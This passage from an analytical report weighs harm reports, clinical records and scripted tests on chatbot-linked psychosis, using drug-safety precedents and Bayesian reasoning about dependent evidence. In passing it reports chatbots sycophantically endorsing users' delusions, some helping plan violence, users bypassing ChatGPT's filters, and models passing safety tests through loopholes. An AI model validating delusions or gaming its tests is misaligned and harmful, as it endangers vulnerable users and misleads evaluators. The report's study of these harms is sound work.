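However, the results of a keyword search depend on what clinicians ask and write, and both can change after a news story. University of Michigan Health's *AI and psychosis* describes a psychiatrist who had heard of psychosis involving chatbots and, though he had not yet treated a case, had started asking his patients about their chatbot use. In Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations*, researchers recommend that all clinicians routinely ask about it. According to Aarhus University, the leader of the Danish study thinks greater awareness among staff probably explains part of the rise in notes about harmful use.

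When clinicians ask about chatbots more often, recorded cases of harm can rise sharply even if actual harm does not. If chatbots harmed 100 of a hospital's patients every year, and clinicians asked 5% of them about chatbots in 2023 and 40% in 2025, recorded cases would rise from five to 40. An analyst can check for this by also counting neutral mentions of chatbots. If clinicians are asking more often, notes that mention using chatbots for recipes or homework should become more common too. This check would miss a change in how clinicians interpret chatbot use. For instance, a psychiatrist who had read about "AI psychosis" might begin to describe as harmful the kind of use they had previously called a hobby.

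Evidence from clinical records can also appear among the public reports. The OECD's incident monitor lists the Danish study as an incident, under the title *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026). An analyst who treated that entry and the hospital data as separate evidence would count the same patients twice.

### Designs that could separate cause from effect

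**Within-person comparison.** Investigators can compare a person's symptoms after weeks of heavy chatbot use with their symptoms after weeks of light use. Genes, upbringing and past illness are the same in both, so they cannot explain a difference. However, an approaching manic episode may increase both chatbot use and symptoms in the same week, producing a difference that the chatbot did not cause.

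Mehta and colleagues made a comparison of this kind using 390,447 individual messages from 19 people, recruited from the Human Line Project and through contacts in the media. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. The researchers found that the chatbot's messages helped to predict the user's later messages, even after accounting for what the user had already written. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker at first than the user's influence on the chatbot, but it faded more slowly.

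Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that the order of messages does not prove cause. The labels found only 80% of the user messages that human raters considered delusional. If they missed a user's first hint of a belief but caught the chatbot's enthusiastic reply, the chatbot would wrongly seem to have introduced the belief. The logs also do not show who became ill. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a study that would help with this by comparing patients' logs with their mental health history and treatment records.

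**Staggered product changes.** A company could release an update to randomly chosen users a month before everyone else. Early symptoms could not influence who received it first, which rules out reverse causation. Suppose each group has five million users, and 2 in 100,000 would be admitted to hospital with psychosis that month anyway. If the update added one more per 100,000, there would be about 150 admissions in the early group and 100 in the other. If the update had no effect, a gap that large would occur in fewer than 1 in 500 trials.

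The difficulty is linking the company's records of who received the update to hospitals' records of who was admitted without exposing patients' private data. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used random assignment on a small scale, allocating participants to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and varying how sycophantic the chatbot was. Another group had no conversation. But the conversations lasted four minutes at most.

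In a prospective cohort study, investigators enrol people before they become ill, record their chatbot use from logs and ask everyone about symptoms at fixed intervals, so news stories have less influence on who gets asked. Investigators can also measure symptoms at the start and compare heavy and light users who were equally well then, though the two groups may still differ in unmeasured ways, such as drug use.

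A cohort study is most practical among people already at high risk of psychosis. If 10% of participants developed it during the study, investigators would need to follow about 1,000 people to observe 100 cases. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, they would need to follow a million. The results might not apply to users at ordinary risk, but they would cover the group that clinicians worry about most.

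## Comparing reports with tests: lessons from drug trials

Large studies of that kind don't yet exist for chatbots, so analysts mostly have to compare harm reports with the tests and small trials available. Epidemiologists often have the same problem when studying diseases, and some have written rules for combining studies that have different weaknesses. Drug regulators have also compared reports with trials many times, and the results sometimes conflicted.

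### The rules of triangulation

Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, propose five minimum criteria:

1. Researchers compare results from at least two approaches, and ideally more, whose main biases are different and unrelated.
2. Every approach addresses the same causal question.
3. The comparison allows for differences in how long people were exposed, and when.
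4. Researchers name the main biases of each approach.
5. They state which way each bias should push the result, where they can. Ideally, some of the biases push in opposite directions.

*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* describes triangulation as mainly prospective, meaning that researchers choose complementary approaches before they start. It is best to write down the expected biases then too, because an analyst who waits for the results can usually think of a bias that explains away any unwelcome result.

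When two comparisons are biased in opposite directions but point to the same conclusion, bias is unlikely to explain the result. Suppose researchers suspect that a habit causes bowel cancer and ask people with the disease about it. These patients may over-report the habit compared with healthy people, which would exaggerate its effect. Patients with other cancers are more likely to over-report it to a similar degree, but if the habit also causes those cancers, comparing the two groups of patients will understate its effect. If the habit is more common among bowel cancer patients in both comparisons, neither bias is a good explanation.

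Lawlor and colleagues use research on blood pressure to show why length of exposure matters. The reduction in heart disease from lower blood pressure was smallest in drug trials, larger in studies that followed healthy adults, and largest in studies of people whose genes lower their blood pressure from birth. The likely biases would have exaggerated the effect in the drug trials and the follow-up studies, so they could not explain why the genetic studies found the largest effect. Length of exposure could explain it, because people had lower blood pressure for an average of about 5 years in the trials, 13 in the follow-up studies and 55 in the genetic studies.

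Applying several statistical methods to the same data is not triangulation. If the ROR, the PRR and the IC calculated from one set of chatbot reports are all high, publicity could still be the reason, because it would raise all three.

For chatbots, the causal question might be whether a particular update increases psychosis. These are the likely biases of four approaches to it:

| Evidence | Main bias | Likely direction |
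|---|---|---|
| Harm reports before and after the update | Publicity | Exaggerates the effect |
| Medical records of heavy and light users | Early illness leads to heavier use | Exaggerates the effect |
| Randomised trial of brief use by volunteers | Too little use, few vulnerable people | Understates the effect |
| Staggered release linked to hospital admissions | Errors in matching users to patients | Understates the effect |

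If reports and medical records both suggested harm, their agreement would be fairly weak evidence, because both are likely to overestimate harm and news stories can affect both. Agreement between reports and the results of a staggered release would be much stronger evidence.

The table leaves out scripted tests, which do not measure psychosis. But scripted tests and reports with transcripts can both address a narrower question, such as whether one version of a chatbot endorses delusions more often than another. Their main biases differ. People may be more likely to submit transcripts from a notorious version, while the simulated users in scripted tests may be unrealistic.

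### Varenicline: a strong signal that a trial did not support

Varenicline, sold as Chantix, helps people stop smoking. The FDA approved it in May 2006 and soon received reports of suicidal behaviour, while similar stories appeared in the press and online (Davies and Thomas, 2016, *The Food and Drug Administration and varenicline*). The agency announced a safety review in November 2007 and required a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, in July 2009.

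In *Suicidal Behavior and Depression in Smoking Cessation Treatments*, Moore, Furberg and colleagues (2011) analysed American reports of serious events from 1998 to September 2010. They compared varenicline and bupropion, two drugs used to quit smoking, with nicotine replacement.

| Treatment | Reports of depression, suicidal behaviour or self-injury | Other serious reports | ROR (95% interval) |
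|---|---|---|---|
| Varenicline | 2,925 | 6,650 | 8.4 (6.8 to 10.4) |
| Bupropion | 229 | 1,522 | 2.9 (2.3 to 3.7) |
| Nicotine replacement | 95 | 1,822 | Comparator |

They also made several sensible checks. They excluded reports explicitly linked to legal claims, and repeated the analysis without patients who took other drugs that carry suicide warnings. Headache and pain, their negative control, made up similar shares of the reports for all three treatments. Moore, Furberg and colleagues thought this strengthened the evidence that the difference in depression and suicidal behaviour was real.

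The FDA had meanwhile required the manufacturers to run a large trial, called EAGLES. Investigators randomly assigned smokers to varenicline, bupropion, nicotine patches or a placebo for 12 weeks, without patients or staff knowing who had which. They analysed the 8,058 people who took at least one dose, about half of whom had a psychiatric disorder. FDA (2016) gives the share of each group that had a clinically significant psychiatric event:

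| Participants | Varenicline | Bupropion | Nicotine patch | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No psychiatric disorder | 3.1% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Psychiatric disorder | 12.2% | 11.8% | 9.8% | 9.5% |

If varenicline had multiplied the odds of these events by 8.4 compared with nicotine replacement, about 22% of the people without a psychiatric disorder would have had such an event, rather than the 3.1% who did. The FDA removed the boxed warning in December 2016.

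The FDA kept the boxed warning on varenicline until it had results from the randomised comparison in EAGLES, although two studies of American military patients and veterans had already found no clear increase in psychiatric hospital admissions among people prescribed the drug. The hazard ratios in those two studies, which compare the rates of admission, were 0.76 and 1.14, and the higher of the two upper confidence limits was 2.34.

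It is not clear why the ROR was so high. Davies and Thomas argue that smokers who took varenicline were probably at higher risk of psychiatric problems before they started. Publicity may have contributed too, because about two-thirds of varenicline's time on the market up to September 2010 came after the FDA announced its review. Headache and pain would have been a poor control for that publicity, because it concerned suicide and depression and gave people no particular reason to report a headache.

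EAGLES did not prove that varenicline is safe for everyone. Among people with a psychiatric disorder, the FDA's figures show an event rate 2.7 percentage points higher with varenicline than with placebo (95% interval about 0 to 5.4), while the trial's published analysis shows a difference of 1.6 points. *Estimation of risk of neuropsychiatric adverse events* (Beard, Jackson and colleagues, 2021) compared how well the results fitted two assumptions: that varenicline had no effect, and that it increased risk by roughly the amount the trial was designed to detect. The results were about 12 times as likely under the first assumption as under the second for people without a psychiatric disorder, but only about twice as likely for people with one, which Beard and colleagues consider inconclusive.

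The trial also excluded people whose psychiatric illness was unstable or whom investigators considered at high risk of suicidal behaviour. *The psychiatric effects of varenicline on patients with depression* (Yeung, Long and colleagues, 2015) reports that trials before approval excluded people with psychiatric disorders altogether. Chatbot trials that screen out vulnerable people likewise can't measure harm to them.

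Beard and colleagues note that the EAGLES investigators based their main outcome on earlier reports, choosing symptoms such as agitation, paranoia and suicidal thoughts. This made the trial relevant to the reports without biasing it towards confirming them, because the investigators looked for the same symptoms in every group.

### Antidepressants: trials that supported the concern

Antidepressants also attracted heavy publicity about suicide, but in their case trials supported the concern, at least for young people. In 2004 the FDA pooled placebo-controlled trials in more than 4,400 children and adolescents and found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in 4% of those taking antidepressants, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo (*The addition of fluoxetine to cognitive behavioural therapy for youth depression (YoDA-C)*). None of the participants died by suicide. The FDA issued a boxed warning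 that October (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020, *Duty to Warn*).

Pooling the trials was decisive, because only one of the 24 had a statistically significant result by itself. The harm was also common enough for trials to detect, at an extra 2 cases per 100 patients. That is 200 times as many as an extra 1 per 10,000.

Later analyses were less consistent. One found rates of 3% with antidepressants and 2% with a placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. Another found rates of 4% and 2.5% among adolescents, a statistically significant difference. *Risk of Suicidal Behaviors and Antidepressant Exposure Among Children and Adolescents* also found an increased risk, but it cites several recent analyses of trials that found no significant increase except with venlafaxine.

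The effect also depended on age. *Relationship Between Antidepressants and Suicide Attempts* describes an analysis of 372 trials with nearly 100,000 patients. Overall, the odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour were 17% lower with antidepressants. The risk was significantly lower in patients aged 65 and over. An analyst who compared reports about teenagers with trials in older adults would have seen a conflict, even though both may have been accurate.

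### Weight-loss drugs and a flu vaccine

In 2023 the European Medicines Agency began reviewing GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, after Iceland's regulator passed on reports of suicidal thoughts and self-injury. The agency's safety committee compared the reports with trial results and studies of health records, and concluded in April 2024 that the evidence did not support a causal link. These comparisons mattered because people with obesity or diabetes are more prone to depression whichever drug they take.

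Reports can also reveal a real harm that trials miss, as they did with Pandemrix, a vaccine against the 2009 swine flu. In August 2010 Swedish and Finnish authorities announced that doctors had reported narcolepsy, a disorder that causes sudden sleep during the day, in vaccinated children and teenagers. The harm was too rare for the trials before approval to detect. Later studies found a much higher rate of narcolepsy in vaccinated young people than in unvaccinated ones. Finnish researchers ended their main comparison before the media coverage began, to limit the effect of publicity.

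Reports of narcolepsy after the vaccine were easier to interpret than reports of delusions after chatbot use, because narcolepsy is rare in children and health records show who had the vaccine and when.

### How often later research confirms a signal

Cutroneo and colleagues observe that regulators overlook most published disproportionality analyses and that later research does not corroborate them, but they give no percentage. Some analyses may be uncorroborated only because nobody has checked them. If researchers followed up 20 of 100 signals and confirmed 12, the confirmation rate would be 12% of all signals but 60% of those investigated. The 20 would probably not be typical, because researchers tend to follow up the most plausible signals.

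A confirmation rate also depends on what counts as confirmation. A study that counted changes to drug labels would have recorded varenicline's suspected harm as confirmed in 2009, when the FDA added the boxed warning. But the FDA based that warning on case reports, so it was not independent confirmation. A study that waited for the 2016 randomised trial would not have recorded the harm as confirmed.

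Some studies found a modest correlation between disproportionality and relative risk, but according to Cutroneo and colleagues, it was limited to reactions that are objective, predictable from how the drug works and unrelated to the illness it treats. Delusions after chatbot use do not fit this description well, so an analyst should not assume that a chatbot signal is as likely to be real as a typical drug signal.

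### Matching reports with tests

The drug cases suggest five conditions to check before deciding that a report and a test agree or conflict:

| Condition | Good match | Poor match |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Both concern agreement with grandiose beliefs | The test is about instructions for suicide |
| Model version | The test used the version in the report, on the same app or website | The test used a later model through the API |
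| Type of user | The simulated user has similar symptoms and is of similar age | The simulated user is a healthy adult |
| Length of use | Both involve weeks of conversation | The test stops after ten exchanges |
| Harm | Both count new or worsening delusions | The study measures how certain people feel after a quarrel |

A scripted test can meet the first four conditions but not the fifth, because it involves no one who could be harmed. A trial with human participants could meet all five, although none described so far does.

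The harm condition covers severity as well as type. *Antidepressants for smoking cessation*, a review of trials, concluded that bupropion increases psychiatric events. EAGLES found no significant increase, even though it supplied over 95% of the review's data on these events. The results probably differ because the main EAGLES analysis counted only moderate and severe events, while the review also counted mild ones. Two chatbot studies could disagree in the same way if one counted any odd belief and the other counted only delusions that led to hospital treatment.

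It is best to judge each condition separately as matched, unmatched or unknown. Combining them into one score would suggest that a close match on behaviour can make up for testing the wrong model. An unknown condition should not count as a match, even though the model version will often be unknown.

Few reports may meet all five conditions. If 60% of 200 reports met each condition, and the conditions were independent of one another, only about 16 reports would meet all five. The analyst could still use the rest to look for new kinds of harm, but they would be weak evidence for or against a particular test result.

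### When reports and tests agree

Suppose reports with transcripts show a chatbot endorsing grandiose beliefs, and a matched test finds that it does so more often than its predecessor. This is good evidence about the chatbot's behaviour, provided the testers did not simply build the test from the same transcripts. Showing that the behaviour causes harm still requires comparing what happened to people, as the antidepressant trials did.

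Reports and tests can also both show no sign of harm. This is reassuring only if each method could have detected a harm, and some harms are hard to detect with either. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* notes that dependence and other slow-building harms rarely produce a single event to report. Short tests are also likely to miss them, so both methods could show nothing even when people are being harmed.

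### When only the test finds a problem

A test may find bad behaviour even though nobody has reported harm. The behaviour may be harmless, or the simulated user may have provoked it in a way that real people seldom do. But the chatbot may also have too few users for a report to be likely.

An analyst can check whether an absence of reports is informative by estimating how many to expect. Suppose a chatbot has 200,000 users and harms one in 10,000 of them, and one in 50 of those harmed reports it. Then 20 people would be harmed, but the expected number of reports would be only 0.4, with a 67% chance of none. With 100 million users, the expected number would be 200, so an absence of reports would be good evidence that the harm was rarer than assumed, or that people were much less likely to report it.

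This calculation needs a range of reporting rates because nobody knows the true rate. If the conclusion changes when the assumed rate falls from one in 50 to one in 5,000, the lack of reports provides little information.

### When only the reports show a problem

If people report a harm but tests don't find it, the reports may be misleading, as the high ROR for varenicline apparently was, or the tests may have been unable to detect the harm, as with Pandemrix. For chatbots, the most practical way to investigate is to repeat the test under conditions closer to those in the reports. If a test of ten exchanges finds nothing but the reports describe weeks of use, the investigator should test longer conversations before dismissing the reports.

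A model may also pass a test by exploiting a loophole in it, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this has become more common. A pass is therefore more convincing if someone has read the conversations and checked that the chatbot responded well.

Another possibility is that the fault lies outside the model. An app might offer an adult companion character to children, for instance. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* argues that such failures are behind most reported harm to children. Its researchers assigned one primary cause to each of 1,331 incidents:

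| Primary cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people or organisations deployed the system | 779 | 58.5% |
| Misuse or abuse | 297 | 22.3% |
| The model's behaviour or a technical failure | 196 | 14.7% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4.4% |

The paper concludes that model evaluations alone cannot anticipate the kinds of harm most common in these incidents. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. The researchers did not look up any system's benchmark scores, so they could not count how many incidents a benchmark had missed.

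The conclusion also depends heavily on where they drew the line between a model and its deployment. They placed 146 incidents of over-reliance or misleadingly human-like design under deployment. But a test can measure whether a chatbot claims to be sentient or encourages emotional dependence, as several of the tests described earlier do. Counting those 146 incidents as model behaviour would raise the share for model behaviour from 14.7% to 25.7%.

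Another 398 incidents violated "contextual norms". The paper's example is Snap's My AI, which discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. A test with a simulated 13-year-old could have found this. If testing the model could also detect every incident in this group, the detectable share would rise to 55.6%. That is an upper limit, because many of the incidents did not involve a chatbot's replies.

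The whole collection covers much more than chatbots. A third of the incidents concerned sexualisation or sexual exploitation, often involving fake images of children who had never used the system. Others involved robotaxis, video recommendations and a school security system that mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. A test of how a chatbot treats lonely teenagers could not be expected to prevent most of these incidents.

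The coding was only moderately reliable. Coders' agreement on the causes was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, and the researchers treat findings that depend on the causes as provisional. The broad totals may be more reliable. Coders often confused violations of contextual norms with breaches of regulations, or improper use with malicious use, but the two causes in each pair are in the same row of the table, so confusing them would not change the totals.

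Selection is a bigger problem, because incident databases leave out failures that developers found and fixed before release. If tests had caught 800 of 1,000 model failures, only the other 200 could have become incidents. Model failures could therefore make up a small share of the database because the tests work well.

The argument is strongest for harms that build up over a long conversation. In one incident, a 14-year-old who had talked to a Character.AI persona for months died by suicide. The researchers point out that a conversation can end in harm even if no single reply would fail a safety test. This is a good criticism of tests that score each reply alone, and it fits the finding that chatbots often behave worse as conversations get longer. It does not show that tests using longer conversations would also miss the problem.

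A better study would take incidents with a transcript and a known model version, then run existing benchmarks on that version. Researchers unaware of the outcome could judge whether each benchmark covers the behaviour in the transcript. To learn whether the benchmarks distinguish dangerous products from safer ones, the study would also need to run them on similar products with few reported incidents.

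### Predictions to make in advance

A match between reports and a test is more convincing if the analyst used it to predict something they had not yet seen. A good prediction is of a result that publicity or early illness would not also produce.

| Prediction | If the behaviour does harm | If publicity explains the reports | If early illness explains them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of use | Risk rises with use, most steeply for the suspect version | No clear pattern | Risk rises with use of any version |
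| Model version | More harm from versions that did worse in tests | More reports about the version in the news | Little difference if the users are similar |
| Withdrawal of the version | New cases become less common | Reports may increase, including of old cases | New cases continue |
| Negative control | No change | It rises too if it had similar publicity | Depends on whether ill people are prone to it |

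Longer chatbot use could be linked to delusions simply because people in the early stages of illness use chatbots more. It is therefore more informative to predict that the link will be stronger for the chatbot version that did worse in tests. The prediction should also state whether use is measured in hours, messages or weeks, so that the analyst cannot pick the best-fitting measure afterwards.

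Tests can rank several versions of a chatbot, and the analyst can predict that their rates of harm will follow the same order. With three versions, a random guess would get the order right one time in six, so a correct prediction would be weak evidence that the test predicts harm. With five, a random guess would be right only one time in 120. The ranking should come from a test that scores the behaviour described in the reports, since a version that is worse at one thing may be better at another.

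The prediction that cases will decline after a withdrawal is especially useful because the publicity would tend to increase reports. The analyst should count cases by when the delusion began, allow several months for late reports, and divide by the amount of use. Davies and Thomas show that varenicline's sales fell steadily between 2007 and 2014, so a fall in reports over that period might only have reflected fewer patients.

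Test results can help in choosing a negative control for reports of chatbot delusions, meaning a type of report that the same publicity could affect but the update should not. Suppose tests showed that an update made a chatbot more likely to endorse delusions but did not change how often it gave instructions for self-harm, and newspapers covered both problems equally. Reports about self-harm instructions would then make a good control. If they rose as much as reports of delusions, publicity would explain the rise better than the update would.

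The analyst also needs to decide how large a change would count and publish that figure with a date. For example, they might predict that new delusions per million long conversations will fall by at least half within three months after the version is withdrawn. If the rate stays the same, they should become less confident that the version was responsible, even if the original reports closely matched the test.

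## How reports and tests can agree without independent evidence

Agreement between reports and a test can mean very little, even when both cover the same behaviour, model version and length of use. If the investigators based the test on the reports, or the same news story prompted both, the two might have agreed whatever the chatbot was like. This is shared-source dependence, a link between two lines of evidence that makes them agree more often than independent evidence would.

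### How much dependence matters

Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 20% chance that chatbot X endorses delusions unusually often. Users then report delusions. The analyst judges such reports twice as likely if X is unusual in this way as if it is not, so the reports have a likelihood ratio of 2. A laboratory also tests X, which would fail 60% of the time if it were unusual and 20% of the time if it were not, so a failure has a likelihood ratio of 3.

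Bayes' rule combines these figures as odds:

odds after both = odds before × ratio for the reports × ratio for the test, given the reports

A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. The reports double the odds to 0.5, a probability of 33%. If X then fails the test, the odds triple to 1.5, a probability of 60%.

The last ratio is conditional on the reports, so it is 3 only if the reports don't help predict the test result once we know whether X is unusual. *EA3*, a method for combining studies based on real-world data, also multiplies the studies' probabilities, on the stated assumption that researchers conducted the studies independently.

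Now suppose the laboratory took its messages from the reports and kept only those provocative enough to make any chatbot fail. X would fail whether or not it was unusual, so its failure is not evidence either way and the probability stays at 33%. In an intermediate case, the analyst thinks there is an even chance that the laboratory chose its messages this way.

| Invented data | X fails if unusual | X fails if not | Likelihood ratio | Probability after both |
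|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent test | 60% | 20% | 3 | 60% |
| Even chance that any chatbot would fail | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 40% |
| Any chatbot would fail | 100% | 100% | 1 | 33% |

In the middle case, a pass would be as informative as a pass on the independent test. X would pass 20% of the time if it were unusual and 40% of the time if it were not, compared with 40% and 80% on the independent test. Either pass would halve the odds that X is unusual, bringing the probability back to 20%. Messages that are too provocative therefore weaken the evidence from a failure but not from a pass.

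The error grows if the analyst counts several dependent tests as independent. Five failures with a likelihood ratio of 3 each would raise the probability from 33% to over 99% if the tests were independent. If all five tests used messages that any chatbot would fail on, the probability would stay at 33%.

Drug-safety researchers have tried to build these distinctions into a formal method. *E-Synthesis* (De Pretis, Landes and Osimani, 2019) describes a network of probabilities that combines laboratory data, trials and observational studies, and keeps the reliability of each study separate from the strength of its result. The researchers say it needs significant further work before routine use, so an analyst of chatbot harm still has to estimate the effect of dependence by judgement.

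### Whether varied evidence always confirms more

The idea behind this example is what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than uniform evidence, other things being equal. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments* (Hartmann and Bovens, 2001) examined the thesis using probability models and started a long dispute. *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* (Landes, 2020) explains why the thesis can fail in such models. The models assume that an unreliable source answers at random, so repeated, consistent answers from one source are a sign that it is reliable. This added trust in the source can support the hypothesis more than an answer from a second source would.

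*The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) models an unreliable source as one with a systematic bias, like a broken thermometer that always shows the same temperature. In this model, two fully independent sources always confirm a hypothesis more than one source consulted twice. The model fits most of the problems with chatbot evidence better than one that treats unreliable results as random, because a publicity campaign or a biased judge skews results in the same direction every time.

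Even when sources are systematically biased, varying the wrong aspect of the evidence can weaken support for a hypothesis. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier give an example of a hypothesis with a prior probability of 50% and a source that is 75% likely to be reliable. An unreliable source has a one-in-three chance of always giving a positive report, and otherwise always gives a negative one. The hypothesis has two testable consequences, each with a 33% chance of holding if the hypothesis is true and a 1% chance if it is false.

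One positive answer raises the probability of the hypothesis to 79%. Asking the same source about the same consequence again doesn't change that. But if the source also gives a positive answer about the other consequence, the probability falls to 67%, because a source that always says yes is now a better explanation than two unlikely consequences both holding. In the same model, a positive answer about the other consequence from a second source, whose errors are unrelated to the first's, would raise the probability to 93%.

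If one automated judge finds that a chatbot endorsed delusions, claimed to be sentient and encouraged dependence, the three findings may not be independent, because the judge might flag almost everything. Having a different judge score one of the behaviours could be more informative than having the same judge score all three.

Claveau also found exceptions to the thesis when two sources were partly independent. Landes argues that these exceptions arise from an inconsistent measure of partial independence, and they disappear with the simpler measure he proposes. His argument does not affect the fall from 79% to 67%, which involves a single source. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, found further exceptions when they allowed reliable sources to err occasionally and biased sources to answer correctly sometimes. They conclude that the value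 of evidence always depends on assumptions about how it was produced.

Schupbach thinks evidence is usefully diverse when a new result can distinguish the hypothesis from a rival explanation of the earlier results, and that the usual formal definitions of independence miss this. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, considers this account well suited to empirical work but questions whether it extends to agreement between theoretical models. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, argues that agreement is worth little if researchers varied only details they already expected to be irrelevant. Repeating a chatbot test with different names for the simulated users would therefore add little. A test using messages from people who had never complained about a chatbot would add much more, because it could rule out the choice of messages as the explanation for the earlier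 results.

### Tests built from reports

DelusionEval replays conversations from 18 people who said a chatbot had harmed them. In their acknowledgements, Moore and colleagues thank the Human Line Project and two individuals for connecting them with participants. The Human Line Project also collected the 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues coded, which form the largest published collection of reports. About half the delusion reports in that collection described a chatbot validating the person's beliefs. DelusionEval would not independently confirm this pattern, because both studies depend on people who blamed a chatbot and came into contact with the same support group. Some of them may have taken part in both studies.

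Moore and colleagues also took the 16 behaviours in DelusionEval from harmed users' chat logs, which they had analysed earlier. A harmful behaviour that never occurred in those logs would probably be missing from the test, and a new model could show it without scoring worse.

Some child-safety tests start from incident databases. In *Child Safety in Generative AI*, Kong (2026) reviewed guidelines from three organisations and about 250 incidents from two databases, 90 of which were relevant. For the test, Kong took 13 incidents involving education and had a language model write five harmful requests that a student might have made in each. Kong then added 65 safe prompts to the resulting 65 unsafe ones. Most of the 13 incidents were about cheating or academic dishonesty, so 37 of the unsafe prompts were too. An analyst who found that cheating was the main educational problem in both the database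 and the test would be counting the same 13 incidents twice.

Kong used the prompts to test three versions of Llama Guard, a filter that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The filters caught only 48% to 51% of the unsafe prompts. For 65 independent prompts, a rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 38% to 62%. But if the filters gave the same label to all five prompts from each incident, there would be 13 independent results, and the interval would be about 23% to 77%.

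Researchers who build tests from reports can reasonably reply that the reports help them choose which failures to test, and that the test can then show whether the behaviour recurs in new models. The transcripts behind DelusionEval came mainly from GPT-4o, so they could not show how GPT-5.4 would respond. Every model in the test also received the same histories, so the choice of histories cannot easily explain the large differences between models. But a test of this kind does not independently confirm the original reports.

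An investigator can check whether the test messages explain X's failures by giving the same test to chatbots with many users but few complaints. If those chatbots fail as often as X, the test provides little evidence that X is unusual. A second team could also write new messages from a clinical description of delusions, without reading the reports. If X did much worse than its rivals on both sets of messages, the reports' influence on the first set would be a poor explanation for X's worse results.

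### Tests counted as reports

A database of harm can also include tests. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* matched 12 entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database to chatbots and self-harm. Six described individual people, three described safety tests and three summarised a wider problem. An analyst who compared all 12 with published safety tests would have safety tests on both sides of the comparison.

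In the invented data used earlier, product X had 40 delusion reports and a reporting odds ratio of 3.08. If a quarter of those reports were really tests, removing them would lower the ratio to 2.31.

One of the three summaries in the database was based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The framework's main estimate of harmful conversations also relies on figures that OpenAI published in October 2025, apparently in the same statement. The paper notes that the database counts and the main estimate both rose between 2024 and 2025. But nearly all of the rise in the database counts came from the OpenAI entry and one other summary, so the two sources agree partly because both use OpenAI's figures. The number of individual cases also rose, from two to six, but increased press coverage could explain a change that small.

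One entry in the OECD's incident monitor counts a test result as actual harm. *AI Chatbots Facilitate Violence and Harm, Raise Mental Health and Safety Concerns* covers several investigations of chatbots, including some that helped users plan violent attacks. The monitor labelled the entry an incident, which requires actual harm, and an automatically generated note explains why. The note refers to a study in which chatbots gave wrong diagnoses, and treats this as harm that has already happened to users. A wrong answer given to a researcher may be a good reason for concern, but it does not show that a patient followed bad advice.

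Informal tests also get into incident databases. AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT users*, a page listing incidents that affected those users, includes a November 2022 entry about people who deliberately bypassed ChatGPT's content filters. That entry has 11 news reports attached, compared with nine for the entry on a 16-year-old's death. Another entry covers delusions in several people and names four of them. Counting entries would give those four people together the same weight as one group of users bypassing a filter.

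Coders who already separate real users' experiences from deliberate tests can catch these entries by reading each one's original source. They should also mark general warnings. The distinction between experiences and tests also matters to anyone who generates test prompts from a database, because a published test could enter the database as an incident and then become the basis of a new test.

### Selection of extreme cases

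For each behaviour, Moore and colleagues ranked stretches of conversation by how often the behaviour occurred and chose histories from roughly the top tenth, or from a larger share if the behaviour was rare. In the resulting transcripts, an average of 86.2% of the chatbots' replies showed each of the four delusion-linked behaviours. When the researchers gave the same histories to GPT-4o and collected new replies, the average was 50.3%.

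Much of this fall could be regression to the mean, the tendency of results chosen for being extreme to be less extreme when repeated. Suppose a chatbot endorses delusions in a random 30% of its replies, and a researcher divides its conversations into 1,000 stretches of ten replies. By chance, about 47 stretches will contain six or more endorsements. If the researcher keeps only those, the chatbot will seem to endorse delusions 63% of the time. If the unchanged chatbot answers the same messages again, the rate will return to 30%.

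Newer models can therefore look better than they are. GPT-5.4 scored 15.6% in DelusionEval, 70.6 percentage points below the transcripts. But the rerun of GPT-4o also scored 35.9 points below them, so about half of the apparent improvement also appears in an older model. Comparing GPT-5.4 with the rerun of GPT-4o is fairer and still shows a large improvement of 34.7 points (95% interval 27.7 to 41.6).

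Regression to the mean may not explain the whole gap between GPT-4o's replies in the rerun and those in the transcripts. GPT-4o wrote only 64% of the original replies, and Moore and colleagues could not identify the model for another 26%. The rerun also lacked the original products' memory and hidden instructions. They do not measure how much either difference contributed to the gap.

The researchers also selected histories in which the chatbot had discouraged violence or self-harm. If GPT-4o were simply safer outside the original product, it should have discouraged harm more often in the rerun, whereas regression to the mean would make it do so less often. Discouragement of violence fell from 19.1% to 7.2%, which fits regression to the mean, but discouragement of self-harm rose slightly, from 28.0% to 30.0%. The violence histories came from only four people and the self-harm histories from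 six, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

Reports go through a similar selection. Kong found that most of the 90 relevant incidents fitted categories already in the experts' guidelines, and attributed this to how extreme many of the reported cases were. If journalists choose the worst cases and investigators choose the worst moments in them, reports and tests will both make the behaviour look severe, even if it is usually mild.

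An investigator can avoid the problem by using a rerun of the old model as the baseline, as Moore and colleagues' model comparisons do, or by selecting histories by what the user wrote, without looking at the reply. Including a random sample of histories from the same people would also help. So would collecting several replies to each message, since DelusionEval collected only one.

### Publicity that steers both reporters and testers

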